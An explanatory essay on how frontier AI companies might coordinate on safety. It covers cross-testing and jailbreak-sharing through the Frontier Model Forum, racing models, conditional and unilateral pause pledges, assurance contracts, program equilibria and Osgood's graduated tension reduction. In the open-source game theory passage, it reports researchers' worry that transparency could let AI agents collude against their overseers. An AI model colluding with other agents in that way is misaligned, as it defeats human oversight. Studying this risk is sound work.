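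The two companies later discussed a more formal arrangement, which The Information revealed in September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. They had considered a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, and to keep none of the data, according to 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*. Accounts of the outcome differ. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described negotiations as continuing, while Ehsan relayed a report that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

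Bowman and colleagues had expected such joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising. They thought releasing the tests publicly would often be more practical.

### Sharing in private through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, such as new jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they learn only for specified safety and security purposes, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

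The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum says this has made members' models safer, but it gives no figures. The full agreement is not public, as a commenter noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how members enforce it.

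Confidentiality reduces the cost of sharing. If it cut the cost in the four-company example from 0.6 to 0.4, C would have less reason to stay silent. But C would publish in that example to improve its public image, which a confidential disclosure can't do. Members of the Forum have to be motivated instead by what they learn from each other. A company that suffers the same attacks as its rivals gains from exchanging jailbreaks with them even if nobody else hears about it.

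The arrangement does not cover SpaceXAI, which is not a member, although the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. The public also learns nothing from these exchanges, so it cannot use them to put pressure on a company that has something to hide. The Forum argues that companies would share less if doing so could expose them to penalties or trigger a duty to report an incident. That is plausible, but the companies have an interest in making this argument.

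Lawyers have also warned that coordination between the large developers could count as a restriction of output under competition law, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Amodei suggested that the US government consider an exemption for cooperation on safety, while OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, thought this unnecessary. Exchanging jailbreaks doesn't limit anyone's output, so it should be easier to defend than a joint slowdown.

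### When news of capabilities speeds up a race

Some test results also show rivals how powerful a model is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that when one company announces a breakthrough, others feel pressure to respond with their own releases and often cut safety evaluations short. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which makes the risks harder to debate in public.

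Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed the effect of information in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each company has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so the company with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster, in which everyone gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1, and the loser gets less, depending on how much it minds losing. The companies choose only once and cannot make agreements.

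Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger rises as companies learn more about their own capabilities and each other's. In one case, two companies have capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, and the loser always gets a payoff of 0. If neither company knows its own capability or the other's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If both companies' capabilities are public, the trailing company will cut its safety as far as it must to win, because it gets nothing by losing. The leader can stay in front only by reducing its own safety to the size of its lead. With a lead of 0.2, its safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The average lead is 1/3, so the average chance of disaster is about 67%.

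However, a company deciding whether to publish already has a good idea of its own capability, so the relevant figure is the difference between the last two columns below, which give the chance of disaster for two companies under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Neither capability known | Each company knows only its own | Both capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities from 0 to 1, loser gets 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
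| Capabilities from 0 to 1, loser gets 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Capabilities from 0 to 2, loser gets 0 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Publishing capabilities makes no difference on average in the first row, reduces the danger in the second and increases it in the third. In the second row, a company that knows it leads by 0.5 can choose complete safety and still win, because its rival could win only with a safety level below 0.5 and would rather lose and get 0.5. In the third row, suppose the capabilities are 1.8 and 1.7. Companies that know only their own capability choose safety equal to half of it, so the winner's safety is 0.9 and the chance of disaster is 10%. If they know how close they are, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

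Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager took up the question again in 2024. Fudenberg and Koh describe this work as a study of how investment in safety is affected when competitors differ in capability and have incomplete information about it. Real developers are closer to that position than to the complete ignorance in the table's first column of results.

The biggest limitation of the 2016 model is that each company decides only once, so it cannot use what it learns about a rival to reward restraint or respond to cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can observe each other and change speed, and restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. News of a rival's progress is therefore most dangerous when companies can only respond by speeding up.

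### Sharing safety findings without revealing a lead

A company can often share a safety finding without revealing how far ahead it is. If it discovers a jailbreak that works on several developers' models, it can describe the jailbreak and how to block it without mentioning its next model. By contrast, if it announces that an unreleased model can do a week of research in a day, it reveals a lot about its position but gives rivals little help in making their own models safer.

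Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to divide in this way. A model that can carry out a sophisticated cyberattack is a danger others should know about, but it is probably also good at programming. The Frontier Model Forum includes offensive cyber capabilities and model autonomy among the capabilities its members may discuss. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its 2025 announcement, even refers to sharing "capability advances".

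A company could publish only whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and give the detailed scores to an evaluator in confidence. This would hide small differences between companies, although the first announcement of a crossing might still alarm rivals. Alternatively, the company could wait to publish results until the model was on sale, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. By then rivals could test the model themselves, so the results would reveal little about the company's lead. But they would also do little to reassure a rival worried about the company's unreleased models.

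## Conditional pledges and the case for stopping first

A developer afraid of falling behind can promise to stop if its rivals stop too. Making such a conditional pledge is much easier than pausing, and some companies have made one or come close. By autumn 2026, people who wanted AI to develop more slowly were arguing about whether a company should wait for its rivals to stop before stopping itself.

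### Four forms of pause

A company can pause unconditionally, regardless of what its rivals do. It can promise to pause after they have paused, or at the same time as they do. It can also pause alone and announce that it will resume if nobody has followed by a certain date.

| Form of pause | What the company risks | What its rivals learn |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Falling further behind for as long as it keeps its word | It will accept a large loss for the sake of restraint, unless it had little to lose |
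| Conditional on others going first | Nothing until a rival stops | Little until a rival stops and tests the promise |
| Conditional on others joining at once | A rival that joins and then cheats | It claims to prefer joint restraint to a joint race |
| Begun alone, ended if nobody follows | Falling behind until the deadline | It will accept a limited loss for a chance of joint restraint |

Rivals learn little about a company's motives from either kind of conditional promise, because an exploiter can make both. If it can cheat unnoticed, it will promise to stop, wait for its rivals to stop, and then race alone for a payoff of 5. If it can't cheat, it will still make the promise, because it prefers joint restraint to a joint race.

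Rivals learn more from a refusal. A company that won't promise to stop even if everyone else does may think it better for everyone to race than for everyone to stop, perhaps because it considers disaster unlikely. Or it may simply distrust the pledge's wording or the inspectors.

A pledge to stop only if every rival joins commits a company to very little when one of them never will. Suppose four of a company's five rivals would each join with 90% probability, and the fifth with 1%. The chance that all five join is 0.9⁴ × 0.01, or about 0.7%, so the company can present itself as willing to stop with little chance of having to.

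Still, a promise to follow can make it safer for someone else to lead. In the assurance game described earlier, a company holds back only if it is at least 2/3 sure that its rival will too. If a company is 50% sure, and its rival's public promise to stop soon after it does raises that to 70%, the company can go first. But if every company promises to follow and none is willing to lead, they can all keep racing without breaking their promises.

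### Assurance contracts

Suppose two companies each adopt the rule "we will stop if and only if the other stops". Both follow their rules whether they both stop or both race, so the rules alone don't determine what happens. In practice, both are already racing and each is waiting for the other to stop, so they carry on.

One way out is an assurance contract, in which each party signs a promise that takes effect only once enough others have signed. Many crowdfunding sites work like this, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. Some American states have agreed to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the participating states hold a majority of the electoral votes, so a state that signs early gives up nothing in the meantime.

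The number of signatures a contract requires greatly affects its chance of taking effect. Suppose each of four developers would sign with 90% probability and a fifth with 10%. A contract that needs all five has about a 7% chance of taking effect, while one that needs any four has about a 69% chance. A strict requirement has held up the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not. Most nuclear powers stopped testing in the 1990s anyway.

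However, if a contract can take effect without everyone, a company has a reason to stay out. An exploiter would like the other four to sign so that it could race alone and get 5. If the contract needs all five signatures, the exploiter gets 4 by signing and only 2 by staying out. Requiring unanimity therefore brings in exploiters, but it gives a veto to any company that would not stop on any terms.

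Developers could compromise by counting computing power instead of signatures. The contract might take effect once the signatories controlled 90% of the chips suitable for frontier training. A small holdout could not block the contract, but if a developer with more than 10% of those chips refused to sign, the others would not be bound.

To use an assurance contract, developers would need a common definition of the pause, a trusted party to hold the signatures, and a way to check that everyone had stopped. They could all hire the same auditor and give it the power to tell them when to stop. The party holding the signatures could keep them secret until enough companies had signed, so that no company would look weak by signing first. The contract would also have to comply with competition law.

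### Rules that can read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described another way out in 2004. In his version of the game, each player submits a program to choose its move, and each program can read the other's code. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

Tennenholtz's simplest example is a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If two developers in the prisoner's dilemma both submit CliqueBot, both hold back and get 4. If one submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot races, and the developer that switched gets at most 2. Neither gains by switching, although in the ordinary game each would race no matter what it expected the other to do.

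CliqueBot would race even against a program that differed from it only by a comma. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more flexible program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". DupocBot searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it.

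Two copies of DupocBot cooperate when they meet, though this outcome is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks just as circular as "I will if you will".

The explanation rests on a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can prove the statement. Here, the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both programs cooperate. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the argument works even for programs with a limit on their search for proofs, provided the limit is high enough.

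Duclaux and colleagues mention that company bylaws could play the part of a program. A developer could imitate CliqueBot by putting a clause in its charter requiring it to pause if a named rival's charter contained a matching clause. The first company to adopt the clause would not have to stop until the second adopted it too, so neither would have to trust the other in the meantime. A developer could instead imitate DupocBot by having an arbiter read the rival's rules and decide whether they would make the rival pause, even if the wording was different.

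But a company may not follow its charter as reliably as a program follows its code. The rival would need to know that the company had no secret agreement contradicting the clause, that the board could not quickly repeal it, and that staff had stopped the training runs. The company would therefore need much of the verification described earlier as well as a public rule. An arbiter's opinion would also be much weaker than a proof, because it would be a judgement about people.

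Partial information about an opponent can still help cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated prisoner's dilemmas and varied how much programs knew about their opponents. Greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could last as an equilibrium and the amount that emerged as more successful programs became more common. They regard this as a warning because they worry about AI agents colluding against the people who oversee them. Companies trying to agree on a pause want cooperation, so for them the finding supports publishing precise rules for when they would stop.

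### The campaign for a mutual pause

In March 2026 a campaign called Stop the AI Race asked developers to promise to stop AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to do so. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Open Thread 424*, on Astral Codex Ten, says that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already informally agreed to something like this in principle, so the protesters left his company out. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its newly rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy contained no such explicit commitment. Alexander thought the request was reasonable but so unlikely to succeed that the protests would mainly raise awareness.

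The protest put little pressure on Anthropic. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimated that the protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

Hassabis's reply is some evidence that he would prefer a joint pause to a race. But he agreed only informally and in principle, so outsiders have no text to hold Google to, and as chief executive of one division he might not be able to bind the rest of the company. The promise was also easy to give because the campaign's wording required every AI company in the world to agree, which means a start-up with no prospect of training a frontier model could release all the others by refusing. A more useful pledge would list the companies that had to join and what each would stop doing.

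David Krueger, the keynote speaker at the protests, proposed a sequence in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do the same, and finally the pause becomes international. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes him pointing out that no step involves the United States pausing alone. If the companies made their agreement conditional on Chinese developers joining, they might not have to stop until the two governments had also agreed. Until then, the companies' agreement would mostly show politicians that the industry was willing to pause.

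Anthropic took a similar position in June. Tech Trenches, a critic of the company, describes it as a pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." This fairly describes how little the pledge required of Anthropic. The pledge could still have encouraged another company to move first, but only if that company knew what Anthropic would do and how soon, and didn't also have to persuade every other developer.

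OpenAI's vague 2018 promise to help a safety-conscious rival was also conditional, but it required only one such rival to be ahead, so another developer could not block it by holding out.

### Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards

Some developers have adopted the reverse condition, promising to keep certain safeguards but reserving the right to relax them if a rival doesn't keep similar ones. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Anthropic's older policy contained a similar warning.

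A clause like this has an advantage over a conditional pause because the companies start with their safeguards in place, so nobody has to go first. A rival that benefits from those safeguards also has a reason to keep its own, because it knows others may respond if it doesn't. Rodriguez instead sees the clause as a sign of why companies won't slow down by themselves, and she has a point, since it allows a company to lower its safeguards just when somebody else has made the world more dangerous.

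Mistakes are another problem, because a developer can't see exactly what safeguards its rivals use. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that a rival has relaxed its safeguards. The chance that none of them makes this mistake in three years is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. A developer that relaxes its own safeguards because of this mistake gives the other four a real reason to relax theirs.

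OpenAI tried to limit this danger. When it announced the change, it said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge any adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A public acknowledgment gives the rival a chance to correct a misunderstanding. But OpenAI alone would decide whether it had met these conditions. Such a clause would be harder to misuse if an outside evaluator had to confirm the rival's conduct before the company could invoke it.

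### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In March, Alexander wrote an imaginary debate in which a supporter of a pause protests that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" He quoted the campaign group PauseAI, which wanted a treaty that China would also sign. By autumn he thought demands for companies to stop alone were becoming common, and he attacked them in the post *Against SURA*.

SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Alexander used the term for the view that safety-minded companies and countries should stop no matter what their rivals do, and that employees of those companies should quit, with no plan for what happens if the race continues. He supports a negotiated global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it will probably fail. He therefore wants to protect the fallback, Plan C, in which the race continues and the most careful companies try to stay ahead.

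Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, summarises Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under this plan, the safety-minded companies race to widen their lead over the others. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and use their lead to make one system safe, which they release at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up. If they had already stopped, they would have no lead to use.

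Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic stops all frontier training runs and perhaps smaller-scale capabilities research. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If others don't pause in response, the developer resumes training.

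Anthropic's pretraining delay in November had some of these features, since the company moved technical staff to alignment and security. But Anthropic did not make the length of the delay depend on what its rivals did, and it continued much of its other research. The delay was much closer to a short unconditional pause than to the test of rivals' willingness that Irving proposes.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Eli Lifland, 2026) sets out the view of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The group wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. It thinks development should resume only if the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race whatever happens. Even then, development should go as slowly as possible without letting China win, while the United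 States tries to slow China down too.

Both plans therefore include an answer to Alexander's question about what happens if the race continues. They differ in when the pause should end. In Irving's plan, this depends on whether others have paused, while in Lifland's it depends on whether governments can reach an agreement, which could take much longer and is harder to judge. A rival that expects a fixed deadline can wait for it, but an open-ended pause hurts the company that pauses first more if nobody follows.

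### Whether a conditional promise is easier to get

Irving rejects the claim that campaigners would find a conditional promise to stop at least as easy to obtain as an unconditional one, and usually easier. The claim seems to follow because a company willing to stop whatever happens should also be willing to stop if everyone else does.

Irving argues that to keep such a promise, a company must decide whether its rivals have really paused, whether their pauses are good enough, and perhaps whether its own pause would persuade the rest. The evidence will be ambiguous, and some of it will depend on reasoning about what rivals expect each other to do. He says companies don't usually act on evidence like that. A company that pauses on its own terms can give its existing teams clear instructions and later adapt its definition of a pause to fit those of other companies and countries.

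Suppose Google had promised to stop training if Anthropic did, and then learned of Anthropic's six-week delay. Someone at Google would have to decide whether a delay in pretraining counted as stopping while smaller research projects continued. Every executive whose project depended on a new model would have a reason to say it didn't.

Irving is right that a conditional promise is hard to carry out, but this doesn't show that companies would be less willing to make one. Hassabis informally agreed to one while Google kept training. The hard part is getting a promise specific enough that the company can't easily avoid keeping it. For a campaigner who wants to change what a company does, and not just what it says, a limited pause may therefore be no harder to obtain than such a promise.

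This disagreement is about facts, and companies could help settle it. If several adopted precise conditional pledges and kept them after a rival stopped, Irving would prove too pessimistic.

### What stopping would gain and lose

People also disagree about how much a lone pause would improve the chance of an agreement. Alexander doubts that it would help and thinks it could do harm. One possible reason is that a company that falls behind loses political influence. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), an otherwise critical forum post, counts it in Anthropic's favour that commercial success is useful for influencing policy. Lifland, by contrast, expects a pause to show China that the United States is serious. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks resignations have clearly raised the alarm, though getting from public alarm to a treaty is a further step.

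A rough calculation shows how much the case for stopping depends on these estimates. Suppose the chance that AI turns out well is 95% with an international agreement and 75% without one, which is close to Alexander's own level of optimism. Suppose also that the chance of an agreement is 10% if a safety-minded company keeps racing. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 75% = 77%. If the company instead stops for good, and losing its lead reduces the chance of success without an agreement to 70%, stopping is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of an agreement to at least 28%.

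Someone more pessimistic might think the chance of success without an agreement is only 20% and would fall to 15% if the company stopped. For this person, the chance of an agreement has to rise only to about 16%, because an agreement is so much better than the alternative. If the company resumed when nobody followed, and its pause reduced the chance of success by only one percentage point, the optimist would need the chance of an agreement to reach about 14% and the pessimist about 11%. But a temporary pause might do less to bring about an agreement.

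The dispute is partly about how hard alignment is, so two people can agree about how rivals would respond to a pause and still disagree about whether to pause. Alexander thinks a very good version of Plan C would probably work. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that.

CA23 also doubts that the lead Plan C relies on will exist. The post describes Anthropic's real strategy as much like Plan C, but expects the company to have less than a month's lead when the time comes to use it. If so, Plan C would allow time for very little safety work. A company with such a small lead would also have less to lose by stopping, though it would fall behind its rivals within weeks.

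According to the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continued. Lifland thinks the delay would be slightly longer. If the estimate is roughly right, the case for such a pause rests mainly on the work the company does in the meantime or on the pause's effect on rivals.

Supporters of Plan C also need to show that a careful company can do more good from the front. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic, which includes the comment "you can't do safety from second place", made after the White House accord. But Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei himself admits a company can encourage better practices from second place. A company can set an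 example on testing or security without having the best model, but it must be ahead to carry out the last part of Plan C, which is to use a more advanced system before others have one.

Mowshowitz takes a position between Alexander and the people Alexander criticises. He agrees that Plan C would suffer if every safety-minded company and employee stopped, but thinks the effect of one more person or company stopping is unclear. He expects reasonable forms of stopping to help even Plan C on balance. Whether he is right depends partly on who leaves and who replaces them, and a general argument for or against stopping can't settle that.

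### Whether a careful company may race

Some of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, because it is about values, in particular how far good consequences can justify taking part in something dangerous. Mowshowitz holds that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and he rejects the excuse that somebody else would build it anyway. He accepts, though, that at some point harms and benefits have to count. Alexander gives more weight to what happens after a careful company leaves the race.

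Buterin objects that Plan C fails a test Alexander once promoted: treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. The plan assumes that the companies following it are the good ones, but people on both sides of a conflict usually believe that about themselves. Buterin thinks Plan C is in practice equivalent to a crude call for one's own side to win, although he has only medium confidence in his argument.

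Part of this objection is factual. If each of five companies considered itself the most responsible and followed Plan C, all five would race. A defender could answer that the plan is meant only for companies that really would spend their lead on safety. But rivals cannot easily tell which companies those are, so they may race just as hard against a sincere company as against an insincere one. Even someone who rejects Buterin's ethics has to count that as a drawback of the plan.

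People also disagree about what the world would lose by stopping too much. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the harm from excessive regulation would be tiny compared with the harm from too little. She also thinks there is little risk that people would stop AI and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time, since they would not forget about something so valuable. She compares this worry to that of a man on fire who doesn't want to be put out in case he can never get warm again.

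*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a minor forum post, takes the opposite view, that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk to human survival. It also predicts that a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long collapse in funding and interest, because recent progress has depended on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart.

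Whether investment would return is a factual question, and the answer probably depends on how long the pause lasts. A six-week delay by a company that keeps selling its products is unlikely to end the boom, but an indefinite international ban might. How bad it would be never to build superintelligence is a question of values. Someone could accept wolajacy's prediction of an AI winter and still want a pause, because a long delay is better than a serious chance of extinction.

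### What Amodei rejects

Amodei wrote in his November essay that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely.

The first reason is a serious objection to stopping alone for years, but a much weaker one to a pause that ends if others don't follow, or to a treaty that includes China. Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead leaves more room for a pause than Amodei thinks it does. Lifland agrees that China must not win a race, but he draws the opposite conclusion about what to do first because he thinks only an international agreement could provide enough time.

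Amodei's other two reasons would count even against a pause that everyone joined. If AI can be built safely soon, a long pause would delay its benefits for little gain. Amodei and Lifland differ most on the factual question of how soon AI can be built safely. Lifland reads the essay as suggesting that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Even if they agreed on the facts, they might disagree about how much risk to accept in return for earlier benefits.

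Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined. Amodei supports coordinated pacing, but this leaves the question open because pacing allows training to continue. If he said yes, rivals would know that his objection was to being left behind and could try to address it with a binding agreement. If he said no, they would know that better verification could win his support for slowing down but not for stopping.

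## The order and size of steps

People who disagree about whether to stop first mostly disagree about how rivals would respond. The payoffs used earlier suggest that the response depends partly on whether a rival can see the move before making its own.

Suppose two companies each think there is a 60% chance that racing alone is worth only 3 to the other, and a 40% chance that it is worth 5. If they choose at the same time, both race, even if racing alone is worth only 3 to both. Each needs two-thirds confidence to hold back and has only 60%, so each gets 2.

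Suppose one company stops first and its rival can see this, so the rival no longer has to guess. If racing alone is worth 3 to the rival, it stops too, because stopping is worth 4. If racing alone is worth 5, the rival races and the first company gets 0. Let q be the chance that racing alone is worth 3 to the rival. The first company can then expect 4q from stopping. If it keeps racing, the rival will race too and the first company will get 2, so stopping first pays if 4q ≥ 2, or q ≥ 1/2. If q is 60%, the first company can expect 2.4 from stopping.

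The threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2 because racing has become less attractive. When both companies choose at once, one that races might catch its rival holding back and get 3, but it loses that chance if the rival can see it racing. A company that valued racing alone at 5 would therefore stop first at the same odds, so stopping first doesn't prove good intentions. It doesn't need to, provided that the company can't secretly start again once its rival has stopped.

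### A pause the company can take back

If a company can resume when nobody follows, it risks less by stopping. Suppose the payoffs cover a fixed period, such as a year. A company that stops alone for the first quarter and then races gets 0 for that quarter and 2 for the rest, or 1.5 in all. Stopping first is then at least as good as racing if 4q + 1.5(1 − q) ≥ 2, which requires only q ≥ 0.2.

A pause may also do lasting damage, for example if customers leave and don't come back. If that damage counts as a loss of 1, the company gets 0.5 instead of 1.5 when nobody follows, and q has to be about 0.43.

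| What happens if the rival keeps racing | Company's payoff | Lowest q at which stopping first pays |
|---|---|---|
| The company stays stopped | 0 | 0.50 |
| It resumes after half the period | 1 | 0.33 |
| It resumes after a quarter | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| It resumes after a quarter, with a lasting loss of 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 |

So a company considering a short pause should worry less about the weeks it loses than about what it can't recover afterwards. It also needs to find out quickly whether anyone has followed, so that it can end the pause on time if no one has.

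These figures assume that a willing rival responds at once. If the rival takes a quarter of the period to respond, the company gets 0 for that quarter and 4 for the rest, or 3 in all, and the lowest acceptable q rises from 0.2 to 1/3. Each rival must also be more likely to follow if the pause depends on more of them. If a pause helps only when four rivals all follow, and each decides independently, each needs a 67% chance of following to give a 20% chance that all four will. If the company couldn't take the pause back, each would need an 84% chance.

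A rival may distrust a pause that is so easy to reverse, because the company could resume as soon as the rival stopped. Suppose the rival puts the chance of this at r, racing alone is worth 3 to it, and it could resume a quarter of the period after the company did. Following the pause gives it 4 if the company keeps its word and 1.5 if not. Ignoring the pause gives it 3 for a quarter of the period and 2 for the rest, or 2.25 overall. It should therefore follow if r is below 70%. If it could not resume at all, it would get 0 when the company broke its word, and should follow only if r was below about 44%. An easily reversed pause can thus persuade a fairly suspicious rival, but only if the rival can reverse its own pause just as easily.

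### Osgood's scheme

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed something similar for the Cold War in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side takes a series of conciliatory steps without waiting for an agreement. Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* explains that each step is small and reversible enough not to endanger that side's security.

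A country announces each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the other side to respond in a form it chooses. The country then carries out the step on schedule. It continues the policy for a considerable time even if the other side doesn't respond immediately or a quarrel breaks out elsewhere. If the other side responds well, the next step can be bigger. If the other side takes advantage, the country retaliates in proportion and then returns to the policy.

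The announcement matters because rivals can misread restraint. *Costly Signals*, a Geneva Centre for Security Policy paper on Russia and Ukraine, warns that the other side may take an unexplained concession for weakness and exploit it. It recommends including a clear invitation to reciprocate. If a developer quietly delayed a training run, its rivals might think it had run into technical trouble and feel encouraged to press on.

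Osgood's patience is harder for a company to copy. His rules would have it continue even if its rivals didn't reciprocate, while the revocable pause above ends at a deadline. He could recommend this because each step was supposed to require little enough sacrifice to continue indefinitely. A developer could follow his advice by, for example, waiting two weeks before using a new model in research, but probably not by halting pretraining indefinitely.

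From the 1970s, Svenn Lindskold and colleagues tested parts of Osgood's scheme in laboratory games. People played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a partner who, unknown to them, was following a script. Players generally cooperated more when the partner announced its cooperative moves and then carried them out. Repeated conciliatory moves increased trust, and the ability to retaliate protected the partner from exploitation. These results support these parts of the scheme, but a scripted partner has no shareholders or generals who might make it give up after the first rebuff.

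### What small steps protect against

In papers from 1999 and 2002, the economist Joel Watson used formal models to show how partners who are unsure of each other can gain by starting small and raising the stakes over time. In these models, an untrustworthy partner may betray the other early, when little is at stake, and partners who get through this stage can then cooperate with more at risk.

Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas (2002) considered cooperation that nobody can undo. For example, a company that publishes a safety technique can't take it back if its rivals publish nothing, and can punish them only by publishing no more. Each step therefore has to be small enough that the prospect of further cooperation outweighs what the other side would gain by cheating now. Cooperation builds up gradually and in some cases never reaches the level that would be best for both.

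A developer that divides its restraint into steps has to decide how fast the steps should grow. Suppose that, compared with a joint race, two developers each gain 2 if both fully hold back. If one holds back and an exploiter races, the first loses 2 and the exploiter gains 3. Suppose also that each step accounts for its share of these gains and losses, that the developer takes every step first, and that both race permanently after a betrayal. The table shows how the developer fares against an exploiter, compared with racing from the start.

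| Size of the steps | Exploiter races at the first step | Exploiter races at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | −2 | −2 |
| 10%, then 30%, then 60% | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Three equal steps | −0.7 | +0.7 |

Steps that start small and grow quickly protect the company against a rival that cheats immediately, but they leave it most exposed at the end. Equal steps are riskier at first and safer later. Either approach is much better than doing everything at once.

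The exploiter can work this out too. With steps of 10%, 30% and 60%, it gains 0.3 by racing at the first step and 2.6 by cooperating until the last step and racing then. It will therefore match the small first step, as in Kydd's model when the first round requires too little sacrifice. This means a small first step limits the damage from a bad rival but doesn't help identify one.

### The problem of the last step

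An exploiter that knows which step is the last will race at that step, because it has no further cooperation to lose. If the other company is sure that it faces an exploiter, it will refuse to take the last step. The second-to-last step then becomes the last, so the exploiter will race there instead. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so neither company takes any steps.

Uncertainty can prevent this. As the first calculation in this section showed, a company that is at least half sure its rival prefers joint restraint will still take the last step. An exploiter that hopes to benefit will cooperate until then. Companies can also leave the number of steps open, so that nobody knows which is the last, or make the last step small.

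Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, studied the problem in the laboratory. They had 110 students at the University of Wisconsin play 1,100 games, each a prisoner's dilemma played twice by the same pair. In each round, a player could either take some points or give the partner three times as many. The total at stake was the same in every game, but the share at stake in each round varied.

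| Share of the stakes in the second round | Players who cooperated in round one | Players who cooperated in round two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% |
| 50% | 42% | 14% |
| 90% | 78% | 8% |

When most of the stakes were in the second round, players were keen to look cooperative in the first but very rarely cooperated in the second. In games with something at stake in both rounds, both players cooperated in the first round 232 times. Both cooperated again in the second round in only 26 of those games, or about 11%.

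Starting small still helped a little. Pairs earned most, 32.7 points on average, when 60% of the stakes came in the second round. They earned 31.2 points with equal rounds and 26.0 when 90% of the stakes came in the second. Full cooperation would have earned them 60. In a later experiment, reported in *Starting Small* (2016), Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson let players choose how to divide the stakes. The players learned to start small by themselves and benefited more than when the experimenters imposed the same division.

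### When gradual steps work better

Andreoni and Samuelson's players always earned more points by betraying a cooperative partner. If the companies are instead in an assurance game, fear of betrayal is a bigger obstacle than temptation, and gradual steps may work better.

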